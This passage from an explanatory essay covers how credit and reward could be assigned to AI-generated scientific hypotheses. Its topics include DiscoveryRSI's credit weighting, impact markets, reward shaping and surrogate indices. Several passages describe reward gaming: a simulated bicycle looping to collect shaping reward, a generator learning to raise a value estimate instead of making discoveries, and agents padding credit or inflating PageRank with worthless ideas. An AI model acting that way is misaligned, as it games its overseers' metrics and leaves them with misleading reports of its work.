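Here $r$ is its rank among comparable hypotheses, from 0 to 1, and $n$ is the number of comparisons. The bonus $p$ is 1 if another agent judged that the version made real progress over its parent or repaired an important defect, and 0 otherwise. Hypotheses that are invalid, repetitive or not yet compared get no weight. A hypothesis with a rank of 0.9, six comparisons, an uncertainty of 4 and the bonus has a weight of 1.43.

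The next step divides this weight among the agents with a documented contribution. The Lead gets 20 percent for coordination, and the agents that produced or supported the hypothesis split the other 80 percent equally. With one Lead, one Generation agent and one Evolution agent, a weight of 1.43 gives them 0.29, 0.57 and 0.57. A stored file identical to one the agent wrote can document a contribution. Working in the same session or proposing a parent version earns no credit, and if the records don't identify a contributor, that share stays unassigned.

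A fixed rule sets these shares, regardless of how much each agent mattered. An Evolution agent that added a decisive control experiment would get the same 0.4 as one that added a minor analysis. Removal credit and the Shapley value are meant to distinguish such contributions. Equal shares also allow padding, because a third agent would get 0.27 for a trivial but documented contribution.

Two limits stop agents from accumulating credit through repetition. All versions of the same scientific question share a budget of 2, so ten versions with a weight of 1 each would count for only 0.2 each. There is also a cap on each history, which is the record of one run of one agent:

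$$w_i = \min\left(W_{\max},\; \sum_h b_{ih}\right)$$

Here $b_{ih}$ is the credit that history $i$ receives from hypothesis $h$ after sharing and budget limits, and $W_{\max}$ is 2.

Finally, a language model with 27 billion parameters learns to imitate the credited actions, and training gives more weight to histories with more credit. Of 15,792 histories, 2,397 qualified for training. About 2 percent of their text served as a target for imitation, and the rest provided context.

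Credit influences this training less than you would expect from the formulas. Before training, DiscoveryRSI rescales the weights so that every group of related histories within a field has the same total influence. A group that produced excellent hypotheses therefore affects the model no more than a group that produced mediocre ones. The weights are also never negative, so the training doesn't directly discourage the actions that led to a poor hypothesis.

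### What the training achieved

GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the judge, scored hypotheses for 241 research questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rose from 4.86 for the original model to 5.18 after one round of training and 5.39 after two. The gains were in the design of the tests:

| Quality | Original model | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | 4.00 | 6.20 |
| Alternative explanations | 4.44 | 5.98 |
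| Feasibility | 4.79 | 5.87 |
| Whether data can settle the question | 3.73 | 4.99 |
| Importance | 6.48 | 6.04 |
| Novelty | 4.87 | 4.58 |

The agents also started again with a new question less often, in 21.7 percent of episodes before training and 5.0 percent after two rounds. The bonus for improving on a parent may have contributed, because a new question has no parent to improve on.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the credit system, because DiscoveryRSI reports no comparison with a model trained on the same histories with equal weights. AI judges also supplied both the training credit and the final scores, so some of the gain may reflect preferences the judges share.

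Ratings were more mixed when 27 reviewers with medical or bioscience backgrounds scored 292 proposals on four-point scales, without knowing which model had written them. DiscoveryRSI's proposals scored higher than GPT-6 Luna's for importance (3.10 against 2.94) and for keeping claims within the evidence, but lower for alternative explanations, fit with the data and informative results.

### Matches with later papers

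DiscoveryRSI also reports that later publications matched 6.3 percent of its hypothesis versions (74 of 1,176), compared with 2.5 percent for GPT-6 and 2.3 percent for Claude Opus 5. To find matches, the researchers collected 16,440 publications and kept those that appeared after each model's cutoff date. A program first searched for a publication that shared at least three significant words with the hypothesis. GPT-6 Luna then judged whether the publication offered a relevant experimental design, comparison, measurement or gap in the evidence. A match did not require the publication to test or confirm the hypothesis.

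The comparison between models is weak, partly because their different cutoffs gave them unequal periods of publications to match. The collection ended in October 2026. DiscoveryRSI built its model on the Qwen family, which had a cutoff of April 2025, so it had about 18 months of publications to match. Claude, with a cutoff of May 2026, had about five months. DeepSeek, which reached 5.4 percent, had a cutoff of September 2026 and so had six weeks at most. DiscoveryRSI's agents also consulted literature as they worked, and the protocol describes no check that they had not already read the matching papers.

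The word search also put Claude at a disadvantage. Claude's proposals were very long, and the search covered only the first 6,000 characters, which often contained revision notes instead of science. Only 15 of Claude's 131 proposals passed the search, compared with 355 of DiscoveryRSI's 1,176. Among the proposals that passed, the match rates were almost the same, at 20.0 percent for Claude and 20.8 percent for DiscoveryRSI. When the researchers searched with Claude's titles instead, 95 proposals passed. If a fifth of those were matches, Claude's match rate across all its proposals would be about 14.5 percent. However, nobody has judged the additional proposals that passed, and a title search might raise DiscoveryRSI's rate too.

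Even a fair comparison would not have affected the training, because DiscoveryRSI gives credit before any result is known. Its scores are interim estimates, and the paper states that they do not represent the probability that a hypothesis is true. The system therefore addresses who contributed but does not remove the reward delay. If a trial validated one of the hypotheses in 2048, engineers could still use the system's records to trace that hypothesis to the histories behind it and replace the critics' score with the real outcome. DiscoveryRSI lists laboratory validation as future work.

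### Payment after validation

Tomašev and colleagues propose a market that would reward ideas after the outcome is known. An AI system with the protein hypothesis would first register a hash of it, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. A dated hash on a public ledger proves that the idea existed by that date without revealing it. Other AI agents would then bet computing credits on whether the idea is sound and testable, and their forecasts would set its price. A laboratory could buy part of the rights and run the test. If the hypothesis were validated, a smart contract (a program that pays out when a set condition is met) would send the proposer a royalty.

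This works best when the test is quick and the result is clear. For ideas whose value may take decades to emerge, the proposal adds retroactive funding, which rewards work that has already proved valuable. Matuschak's *Retroactive public goods funding* traces the idea to Optimism, a blockchain company, and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain. They reasoned that people are often much surer of a project's value in hindsight.

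A proposer whose reward may be 20 years away could pay for an experiment today by selling impact certificates, which are tradable shares in any future reward. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* compares them to venture capital for charity. For example, someone with a plan to end malaria in Senegal could sell shares to investors to pay for the work. If the plan succeeded, a foundation would buy the shares at a higher price.

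The market would log every time an AI agent retrieves or builds on an earlier hypothesis, to help decide which ideas deserve a reward. These records form a dependency graph, which shows which ideas used which. Tomašev and colleagues suggest scoring the ideas with PageRank, the measure Google developed to rank web pages. An idea scores highly if many high-scoring ideas used it. When a later product makes money, some of it could go to the ideas the product depended on.

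Unlike DiscoveryRSI, the graph would credit ideas for being ancestors of a success. PageRank measures use rather than truth or importance, so a false idea that thousands of agents built on would score well.

It is also easy to manipulate. In the standard version, every idea starts with the same base score, and 85 percent of each idea's score goes to the ideas it used. If an agent published 100 worthless ideas that all used one of its earlier ideas and nothing else, the earlier idea's score would rise to 86 times that of an idea nobody had used.

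### Faked experiments and floods of claims

Automatic payment requires reliable proof that an experiment took place, since a laboratory with a stake in the royalty could invent a positive result. Tomašev and colleagues propose instruments with secure hardware that signs and dates each measurement. They also propose checking the sensors for tampering and verifying the origin of the samples. Signed data would make measurements harder to fake, but it would not show that the dose was right or that any other auxiliary assumption held.

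For that reason, the proposal also holds back part of the payment until an independent laboratory replicates the result. Choosing the laboratory at random would make it harder for the proposer and the replicator to collude. Replication protects against more errors than signed data does, but it lengthens the delay, and a careless replication could cost the owner of a true hypothesis that part of the payment.

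If a replication failed, the dependency graph would show which later work relied on the result. *GitSwarm* (2026) tested this use of a log with a task in which AI agents had to find the one conclusion whose entire chain of evidence was still valid after earlier results were retracted. Agents with recorded dependencies read a smaller share of the archive than agents that had to work out the dependencies from the text, and the advantage grew with longer chains. The task was artificial, and real research rarely has such a complete record of dependencies.

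Certificates could also encourage a flood of speculative claims. A claim with a 1 in 1,000 chance of earning $1 million is worth $1,000 on average, and an AI system can write one for almost nothing. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge the danger but say only that the design would need "additional care" to discourage it.

Tomašev and colleagues have a more detailed answer to a similar problem, in which laboratories run pointless experiments to sell the negative results. Each laboratory would put down a deposit and lose it if an audit found that the results were false or mass-produced. They concede that deposits favour wealthy institutions. Deposits are also harder to apply to hypotheses, because an auditor would have to distinguish a cynical guess from an honest long shot. A flat fee of more than $1,000 would stop the guesses in this example, but it would also stop honest ideas with the same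 odds.

### Measuring impact and paying in advance

Retroactive funding needs a way to measure how much an idea achieved, and Tomašev and colleagues say that none exists. They hope dependency graphs will improve on citation counts. Optimism's experience with rewarding software projects shows that impact is hard to measure even when the work is recent and public. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programme distributed over $100 million in four rounds. Selected voters judged each project's impact, but they knew different projects and had different ideas of what counted as impact.

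Optimism kept changing how it combined the votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) lists quadratic voting in the first round, averages in the second, and versions of the median in the third and fourth. Briman and colleagues show that under all four rules, voters could sometimes gain by misreporting their views.

Optimism reported that the top project in the third round received about 6,000 OP tokens for each of its more than 100 contributors, while individual applicants averaged about 15,000. The 20 percent of projects that brought in the most fee revenue received only 5 percent of the rewards. That is a failure if the goal is revenue, but not necessarily if the goal is to support free software that everyone uses.

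Optimism later had its members vote on formulas for scoring impact, but it dropped those votes too. Optimism's *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8* explains that voting on the formulas was difficult without technical expertise and could make the results volatile.

The programme has since paused new awards, according to Optimism's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026). It had committed 81.4 million of the 859 million tokens set aside for retroactive funding, and the budget forecasts no payments in the year to April 2027. Optimism wants to evaluate past awards and is concentrating its spending on business customers, so the pause doesn't prove that retroactive funding failed. But it shows the risk of relying on a future funder, since a drug hypothesis may need 22 years and Optimism changed its priorities within about five years of the original proposal.

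Investors would demand a large payout for that wait. Suppose a laboratory sells certificates for $1 million to start work on the protein hypothesis, which has a 4 percent chance of validation after 22 years. To earn an average return of 5 percent a year, investors would need about $73 million if the hypothesis is validated. At 10 percent a year, which is more realistic for such a risky investment, they would need about $200 million.

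Small trials of impact certificates have been discouraging. Manifund, a charity funding platform, ran a market in which investors could use their profits only for donations. *what happened to impact markets*, an account from inside the organisation, says the founders hoped small tests would prove the idea, but these "didn't pan out". Few people had the skill to value the projects, and the arrangements were too much work for the sums involved. After the first investments, the team had nothing to do for six months until the projects were ready to evaluate. The account still calls impact markets the best known way to coordinate charity at scale, and suggests that language models could make projects cheaper to value. It also points out that a charitable founder could get many of the same benefits by starting an ordinary company and selling shares.

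Tomašev and colleagues do not expect certificates alone to solve the cash problem. They describe retroactive funding as a supplement to government grants and also call for publicly funded computing power reserved for basic research.

### Training weight compared with money

DiscoveryRSI turns credit into training weight inside one system, which changes the model's behaviour directly. Money changes a model's behaviour only if its owner responds, for example by retraining it or buying it more computing power. But money is better suited to delayed validation, because the owner can still collect a royalty long after the model that proposed the idea is retired.

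The two also need different kinds of evidence. One organisation runs all of DiscoveryRSI's agents and controls their records, so a rough rule such as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 may be good enough. Companies competing for a royalty would have reason to dispute the rule and falsify the records. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* adds that without detailed records, it may be impossible to tell a machine's discovery from a human discovery that an AI system has reworded.

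In *Clarus*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a prototype that falls between the two. It lets agents from different organisations work on a shared research project and logs what each one does. The agents agree on expected shares of credit before a phase of work and settle the final shares after an audit, by voting, taking turns or accepting an arbitrator's decision. The results update each agent's reputation, which affects who joins later projects. Guo and colleagues demonstrated the prototype by producing a paper. As in DiscoveryRSI, agents can receive credit long before anyone knows whether a hypothesis is true.

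| Part | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training weighted by documented contributions | Built in DiscoveryRSI |
| Credit negotiated between agents from different organisations | Prototype in Clarus |
| Tracing the effects of a retracted result through a log | Tested on an artificial task in GitSwarm |
| Retroactive funding | Used for software by Optimism, now paused |
| Impact certificates | Tried on a small scale by Manifund |
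| Control of real laboratory equipment through Clarus | Designed but not built |
| The full market, from registering a hypothesis to paying for its validation | Proposed by Tomašev and colleagues |

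## Building an interim estimate of an idea's value

Any system that gives credit before the outcome is known, as DiscoveryRSI and Clarus do, needs an interim estimate of each hypothesis's value. The estimate should match the eventual outcome on average. The protein hypothesis is simple enough that its estimate can be calculated exactly.

### Values at each stage

The value at each stage is the product of the chances of passing the remaining tests. As in the RUDDER example, it is 0.04 for a new hypothesis, 0.10 once it passes the assay and 0.20 once it passes the replication. A successful trial raises the value to 1, and a failure at any stage reduces it to 0.

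| Test | Value before | Change after a pass | Change after a failure | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assay | 0.04 | +0.06 | −0.04 | 0.4 × 0.06 − 0.6 × 0.04 = 0 |
| Replication | 0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0 |
| Trial | 0.20 | +0.80 | −0.20 | 0.2 × 0.80 − 0.8 × 0.20 = 0 |

The average change in the estimate is zero at every stage. If engineers expected the assay to raise the estimate on average, they would have a reason to raise it before the assay. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

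### Checking estimates before the outcomes arrive

Estimates that tend to drift up or down must therefore be wrong, and engineers can discover this long before the first trial ends. Suppose a value model assigns 0.04 to new hypotheses, 0.10 to those that pass the assay and 0 to those that fail. If only 30 of the first 100 pass, instead of the expected 40, the average estimate falls from 0.04 to 0.03. Either new hypotheses are worth less than 0.04, or those that pass are worth more than 0.10, or some that fail could still succeed.

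With 100 assays, the average change has a standard error of about 0.005, so a fall of 0.01 is about two standard errors. Measuring the success rate with the same precision would take the final outcomes of about 1,500 hypotheses. Temporal-difference learning uses these changes to correct the estimates, but they are just as useful for auditing a model trained another way.

The check works best on separate groups of hypotheses. A model whose initial estimates are too high for enzymes and too low for receptors could have an average change of zero overall. Engineers can also group hypotheses by how their estimates recently changed. If estimates that have just risen tend to fall at the next stage, the model is overreacting to good results.

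Late reports of failure can produce a false alarm. Suppose 100 hypotheses go through the assay. All 40 passes are reported promptly, but only 30 of the 60 failures are. The average change among the reported results is +0.017, even though every estimate was right. Engineers can avoid this by waiting for the whole batch, or by lowering a hypothesis's estimate as its result becomes more overdue.

The check also misses errors that affect every stage equally. If 10 percent of trials succeed instead of 20, all three estimates are twice as high as they should be. They are still consistent with one another, so the average change stays at zero through the assay and the replication. It becomes −0.10 only when the trial results come in.

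### Paying for changes in the estimate

During training, engineers can use the estimate to give the generator small rewards before the final one. This is called reward shaping, and it can easily teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm described a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

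Ng, Harada and Russell published a solution in 1999, called potential-based reward shaping. Engineers choose a function $\Phi$, the potential, which assigns a number to every state. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this is the change in the potential. Over a path from $s_0$ to $s_T$, everything in between cancels:

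$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

A loop therefore adds no net shaping reward. If every path starts in the same state and the potential always ends at zero, the extra rewards change every path's total by the same amount, so the best policy does not change. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) credits Ng and colleagues with proving that this kind of shaping always preserves the set of optimal policies, and extends their theorem.

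For the protein hypothesis, the potential can equal the estimated value while the hypothesis is pending, and 0 before the proposal and after the final result. Counting the final reward, the generator then receives 0.04 for the proposal, followed by the changes in the table of stage values. RUDDER with a perfect predictor would assign the same amounts.

The potential can come from any source, including an expert's guess, whereas RUDDER's predictor has to learn from completed attempts. The theorem holds even if the guess is bad. If a model wrongly values a hypothesis at 0.50, the generator gains 0.50 on the day of the proposal and loses all of it when the hypothesis fails.

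The rewards have to start before the generator proposes a hypothesis. If they started just after the proposal, a correctly valued hypothesis would receive zero reward on average whether its chance of success was 0.04 or 0.50, so training on those rewards would not favor the better hypothesis.

Interim rewards also have to depend on changes in the estimate. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this method with direct shaping, which rewards the current level of $\Phi$ at every step. Under direct shaping with one reward a year, a hypothesis valued at 0.20 throughout a five-year wait for its trial would receive a total reward of 1, as much as a validated result.

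Grześ describes reward shaping as a way to build knowledge of a problem into the learning process, so that an algorithm finds promising solutions faster. With an accurate estimate of an idea's value, the reward for a proposal arrives immediately and all later rewards average zero, so the generator can ignore them without loss. A poor estimate can slow learning, because the generator learns to propose overrated hypotheses and then has to unlearn this.

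All of this requires the generator to receive the final outcome eventually. Suppose a value model correctly assigns 0.04 to the protein hypothesis but gives 0.10 to a fashionable kind of hypothesis that succeeds only 1 percent of the time. Over complete paths from proposal to outcome, the average reward is 0.04 for the protein hypothesis and 0.01 for the fashionable kind. If training stops on the day of the proposal, the rewards are the value model's estimates, 0.04 and 0.10, and training pushes the generator toward the kind that succeeds less often.

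If training stops before the validation result arrives, the total reward equals the latest estimate, so the generator learns to raise the estimate instead of making discoveries. A company that replaces its model every year would face this problem with nearly every drug hypothesis. The theorem then offers little protection, and the quality of the training depends on how accurate the estimate is and how hard it is to exploit.

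### The surrogate index

The stage values assume known pass rates and treat every pass as equally good. Real early evidence is more detailed and might include the strength of the effect in the assay, the size of the effect in the replication, and signs of toxicity. Medical researchers have long used single early measurements, called surrogates, in place of long-run outcomes, such as tumour size in place of survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measurements into one prediction of the long-run outcome.

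Suppose a company wants to know whether its new generator proposes better hypotheses than its old one. It assigns research projects to the two generators at random and soon has early results, but no trial outcomes. It also has records of older hypotheses with both early results and final outcomes. The surrogate index is the average final outcome in the older records for a given set of early results:

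$$\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}[\,Y\mid S=s,\;X=x,\;\text{older records}\,]$$

$Y$ is the final outcome, $S$ the early measurements, and $X$ whatever the company knew about the project at the start, such as the disease. The company calculates the index for every new hypothesis and compares the averages for the two generators:

$$\tau=\mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X)\mid\text{new generator}]-\mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X)\mid\text{old generator}]$$

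Suppose 20 percent of the older hypotheses that passed both the assay and the replication were eventually validated, and none of the others were. The index is then 0.20 for a hypothesis that passes both tests and 0 for any other. If 30 percent of the new generator's hypotheses pass both tests, compared with 20 percent of the old one's, the average index is 0.06 for the new generator and 0.04 for the old one. The estimated improvement in the validation rate is therefore 2 percentage points, and this estimate is available years before any trial ends.

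The estimate is correct if three assumptions hold.

| Assumption | General meaning | For the two generators |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfounded treatment | After accounting for $X$, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how well they would do anyway | Neither generator got easier projects or better laboratories |
| Surrogacy | Once $S$ and $X$ are known, the treatment provides no further information about the outcome | Hypotheses with the same early results are equally likely to succeed, whichever generator proposed them |
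| Comparability | The same $S$ and $X$ predict the same outcomes in both sets of data | Early results predict success today as they did in the older records |

Random assignment takes care of the first assumption but not the other two.

### When early measurements miss something

Surrogacy fails if an idea affects the outcome by a route that the early measurements don't cover. Suppose the new generator favours proteins that the heart also needs. Drugs that block them work in the diseased tissue, so the hypotheses pass the assay and the replication. But the drugs damage the heart, and only 10 percent of those that reach a trial succeed. The new generator's true validation rate is 3 percent, lower than the old one's 4 percent, although the index predicted 6 percent. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when an early measurement points in the opposite direction from the long-run effect.

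Athey and colleagues derive a formula for such errors. If each generator proposed half of the hypotheses, the formula attributes 2.4 of the 3 percentage points of error to the failure of surrogacy. The other 0.6 points come from a failure of comparability, because trials now succeed less often than the older records predict.

The company can't detect the failure of surrogacy from these data, because neither data set contains both the generator and the final outcome. It can only work out how large the error might be. Suppose the older records correctly predict that 5 percent of all the new hypotheses will be validated. All of those could have come from one generator, giving it a success rate of 10 percent and the other a rate of 0. The new generator's true success rate could therefore be anywhere from 10 percentage points higher than the other's to 10 points lower.

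Adding measurements reduces the risk. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to predict purchases. Clicks may predict purchases well for informative ads, but clickbait attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Also measuring how long visitors stay on the website would probably reduce the error. In the drug example, an early test of heart cells could reveal the problem if the older records include the same test.

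Hidden causes can bias the index even when the early measurements cover every route. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, give the example of a video streaming service, where members with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions. Part of the link between watching and staying subscribed in past records is therefore due to free time, so an index based on those records overestimates the benefit of a change that makes people watch more. Similarly, a well-funded laboratory might get clearer assay results and also run better trials. The index would then overestimate the value of an idea that improved the assay results without bringing any funding.

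Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, correct for hidden causes with indirect measures of them, such as earlier test scores as a sign of ability. Their method could correct for the well-funded laboratory if suitable measures existed. It still assumes that the treatment has no effect outside the early measurements, so it could not correct for the damaged hearts.

### Tests over several years

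Athey and colleagues tested the index on a California programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomized trial in Riverside had found that it raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They set this result aside and tried to recover it from the first few quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records. The older records came from 13,725 people in three other places in California.

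| Quarters of data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme had a large effect at first that later faded, so extending the early average would have been badly wrong. The index was close to the nine-year result after six quarters but much too low after one, and nobody could have known that six quarters were enough without the nine-year result. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of indexes that have matched long-run results in several studies. It would help most with familiar kinds of intervention and least with an unusual hypothesis.

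*Estimating long term treatment effects* tested the method on nine long-running randomized trials in development economics. On average, the method underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations, which the study attributes to missing measurements and errors in the predictive model. Bibaut and colleagues describe an error in the opposite direction, so engineers can't apply a standard correction. The study also found no sign that the bias was smaller when the model predicted outcomes more accurately in the older data. Nine trials are too few to settle this, but the result is a reason not to choose an index on predictive accuracy alone.

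### Two weeks of data at Netflix

Online services can check such predictions within months. Netflix evaluates changes to its recommendations with A/B tests, which give each change to randomly chosen members. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, examined 1,098 experimental groups from 200 of these tests. They used the first 14 days of data to predict each change's average effect over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the measured effect.

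If Netflix had launched every change with a statistically significant benefit, its decisions at two weeks would have matched its decisions at two months about 95 percent of the time. Of the changes it would have launched at two weeks, 79 percent had a significant benefit at two months, and none turned out to be significantly harmful. Those launches would have included 65 percent of all the changes with a significant benefit at two months.

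The 95 percent figure is less informative than the other two. Together, the three percentages imply that only about one change in ten had a significant benefit, so never launching anything would have matched the two-month decisions about 90 percent of the time.

Shorter tests may be worthwhile even if they miss a third of the good changes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues estimate that with two-week tests, Netflix would need to run about 53 percent more tests to get the same benefit, but could run up to four times as many. They assume that extra tests cost almost nothing and that the additional ideas are as good as the earlier ones. The first assumption is unrealistic for a laboratory, where testing each extra hypothesis takes staff and materials.

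### Learning from partial results at Spotify

Spotify faced a problem much like that of a hypothesis generator. It wanted to recommend new podcasts that listeners would keep returning to over 60 days, but by the time it knew which ones those were, they were no longer new. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *Impatient Bandits*, compared three ways of learning:

- **Full delay:** wait 60 days and use only the complete result.
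- **Two-day proxy:** use only whether the listener came back the day after first trying the podcast.
- **Progressive feedback:** predict the 60-day result and update the prediction every day.

All three used Thompson sampling to choose podcasts. The algorithm draws a plausible value for each podcast from a probability distribution based on the data so far, then recommends the podcast with the highest draw. Podcasts with little data can therefore still be recommended.

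Progressive feedback relies on patterns in older podcasts. Reduced to a single early measurement, the update is

$$\hat r_{\text{new}}=\hat r+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,z)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)+v/m}\,(z-\hat z)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the number of return days expected before any data arrive, $z$ is the podcast's average early listening so far, and $\hat z$ is the amount expected. The covariance and variance are taken across older podcasts, $v$ is the variance between listeners, and $m$ is the number of listeners.

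Suppose the model predicts 1.0 days of early listening and 3.5 return days in total, and a new podcast averages 1.3 days of early listening. If the covariance is 0.3, the variance is 0.09 and $v$ is 4, then data from 1,000 listeners raise the predicted total from 3.5 to about 4.5. Data from ten listeners raise it only to 3.7, because such a small sample could easily be unrepresentative.

In simulations based on real listening records for 200 podcasts, the two-day proxy did about as well as progressive feedback for the first month. Then it stopped improving, because it had settled on podcasts that brought people back the next day but didn't keep them coming back for two months. The algorithm that waited for full 60-day results learned nothing for 60 days and then began to catch up. Progressive feedback came close to a hypothetical algorithm that saw every 60-day result immediately.

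*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the study, also includes a simulation in which a new podcast replaced the oldest of 60 every day. Here, waiting for the full results did no better than using the two-day proxy, because podcasts were removed just as their results came in. Progressive feedback had less than half the regret of either. A research field that keeps moving on to new questions is closer to this version of the problem.

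Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test of the method with hundreds of millions of users. For recently released podcasts, listening days per recommendation shown were more than 50 percent higher with progressive feedback than with a model that waited for complete results. Across all podcasts on that part of the home page, the increase was 7 percent. Spotify has since adopted the method for its podcast recommendations.

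The improvement depended on having complete results from older podcasts. Without them, progressive feedback did no better in the simulations than waiting the full 60 days. Similarly, a laboratory that updates its estimates after every assay and replication would need enough fully tested hypotheses to know what each intermediate result predicts.

### What online companies have learned

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 participants from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that long-run effects rarely have the opposite sign from short-run effects. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, a short-run measurement of the same quantity the company cares about in the long run.

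The exceptions often involve quality. Facebook switched off some of its measures against clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most metrics, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted sensational videos, watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks, but it had recovered by three months and then rose above that of the comparison group. A value model that rewards exciting early results could similarly favor research ideas that turn out worse in the long run.

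Participants also warned that a surrogate can fail once people start trying to raise it. For example, activity on day 7 might predict activity on day 60 in past experiments. A team could then send a notification every seven days, which would raise day 7 activity without doing much for day 60 activity. Participants thought an index should be used only for experiments like those that produced it, and even then it can become outdated.

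These are mostly the judgments of people who work with such systems, supported by selected examples. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time. Companies also tend to stop experiments early when results are clearly bad, so there is less long-run data on harmful changes. The participants' main recommendation was to run at least a few long experiments, because without them a company can't check its index.

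### From weeks of user data to years of research

The successful tests cover much shorter periods than most research does. Netflix checked two-week predictions against two-month results. In the 22 years that a drug hypothesis typically takes, Netflix could run more than 120 two-month tests in a row and correct its index after each. The job-training study covered nine years, which is still less than half the time a drug hypothesis takes.

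The online predictions were also easier because the early measurements were part of the final outcome. The first 14 days made up more than a fifth of Netflix's 63-day average, and Spotify's 60-day total included every day that its model had already observed. The job-training study's final outcome also included its early measurements. An assay is separate from the clinical trial whose outcome it is used to predict, and it measures a different kind of event, often in another species or in isolated cells.

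Research also provides far fewer examples. Spotify's data included 8.77 million listening histories, while the US regulator approved only 138 drugs in the five years that McNamee and colleagues studied. The oldest drug programmes have the most complete outcomes, but their early results came from assays that laboratories may no longer use. It is therefore doubtful whether past programmes are comparable even with ordinary new hypotheses, and more doubtful for hypotheses unlike any in the records.

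Laboratories can collect some of the missing evidence by sending a random sample of the hypotheses that failed the assay to a second laboratory. If only hypotheses that pass go on to replication, nobody learns whether zero was the right value for the rest. The second laboratory's results would test that estimate within months, without waiting for a trial.

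## How well models and experts predict which ideas succeed

A surrogate index needs early measurements, but none exist when a generator proposes a hypothesis. At that point, the only possible estimate is a forecast based on the idea's description and the forecaster's existing knowledge. A good forecast would give the generator an immediate reward and help a laboratory decide which of 1,000 proposals to test. Most evidence on the accuracy of these forecasts comes from AI research, where experiments are cheap and often take only hours.

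### Choosing the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave forecasters descriptions of two research ideas and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks, or standard tests. A pair might be two methods of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. The ideas and results came from published papers, and the right answer was the idea that won on more benchmarks.

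On 45 pairs about language processing, groups of five experts spent an average of nine minutes each per pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9 percent, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic, chosen after the results were in, raised accuracy to 60 percent. Wen's team also trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and connected it to a program that searches earlier papers. This system was right on 29 pairs, or 64.4 percent.

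A lead of seven pairs out of 45 is suggestive, but chance could account for much of it. The experts' result is consistent with guessing. Each expert agreed with their group's majority 75.1 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence of a shared view of which ideas work. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69 percent of the time, because each person's vote counts toward it.

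The system scored 77 percent on the full test of 1,585 pairs, each of which included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. GPT-4.1 with the same search program but no training on the older pairs scored 51.9 percent.

The models' chance score depends on how they guess. Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so Wen's team showed them each pair in both orders and counted a changed answer as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25 percent. A model that guessed at random the first time and then always chose the same option again would score 50 percent, so 50 percent is the safer baseline.

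The system might also have used a shortcut, such as picking the newer idea. Both ideas in a pair came from the same paper, and researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to the old ones, so this would often work. But the system did about as well when the older idea had won. Wen and colleagues also tested 289 other features that might reveal the answer, such as how specialized an idea was. Accuracy averaged 81.3 percent when the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5 percent when it pointed to the loser. The system therefore relied on such features somewhat, but it could often choose correctly without them.

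The most demanding test used unpublished ideas from the 2025 execution trial, so no model could have read about them. The system correctly predicted whether an idea would beat an existing method for 21 of 33 ideas, or 63.6 percent. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time. Always predicting that the new idea would fail would have scored the same if 21 of the 33 ideas had failed to beat the existing method.

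### A smaller model and a newer test

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained much smaller models on a similar task. They took 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score. The right answer was the idea that scored better on one leaderboard. A model again had to give the same answer whichever idea came first.

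A model with 8 billion parameters scored 20.1 percent before training and 77.1 percent afterwards. GPT-5, without special training, scored 61.1 percent. The test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas, so this result does not show that the small model could forecast later research.

Mule and colleagues also built a test from leaderboards outside language processing, using papers from 2024 onwards. The model that had scored 77.1 percent scored 45.7 percent on this test, about the same as GPT-5's 46.0 percent, and the best of their other versions reached 49.1 percent. These scores are well above the 25 percent expected from tossing a coin each time, but below the 50 percent expected from a consistent model with no knowledge.

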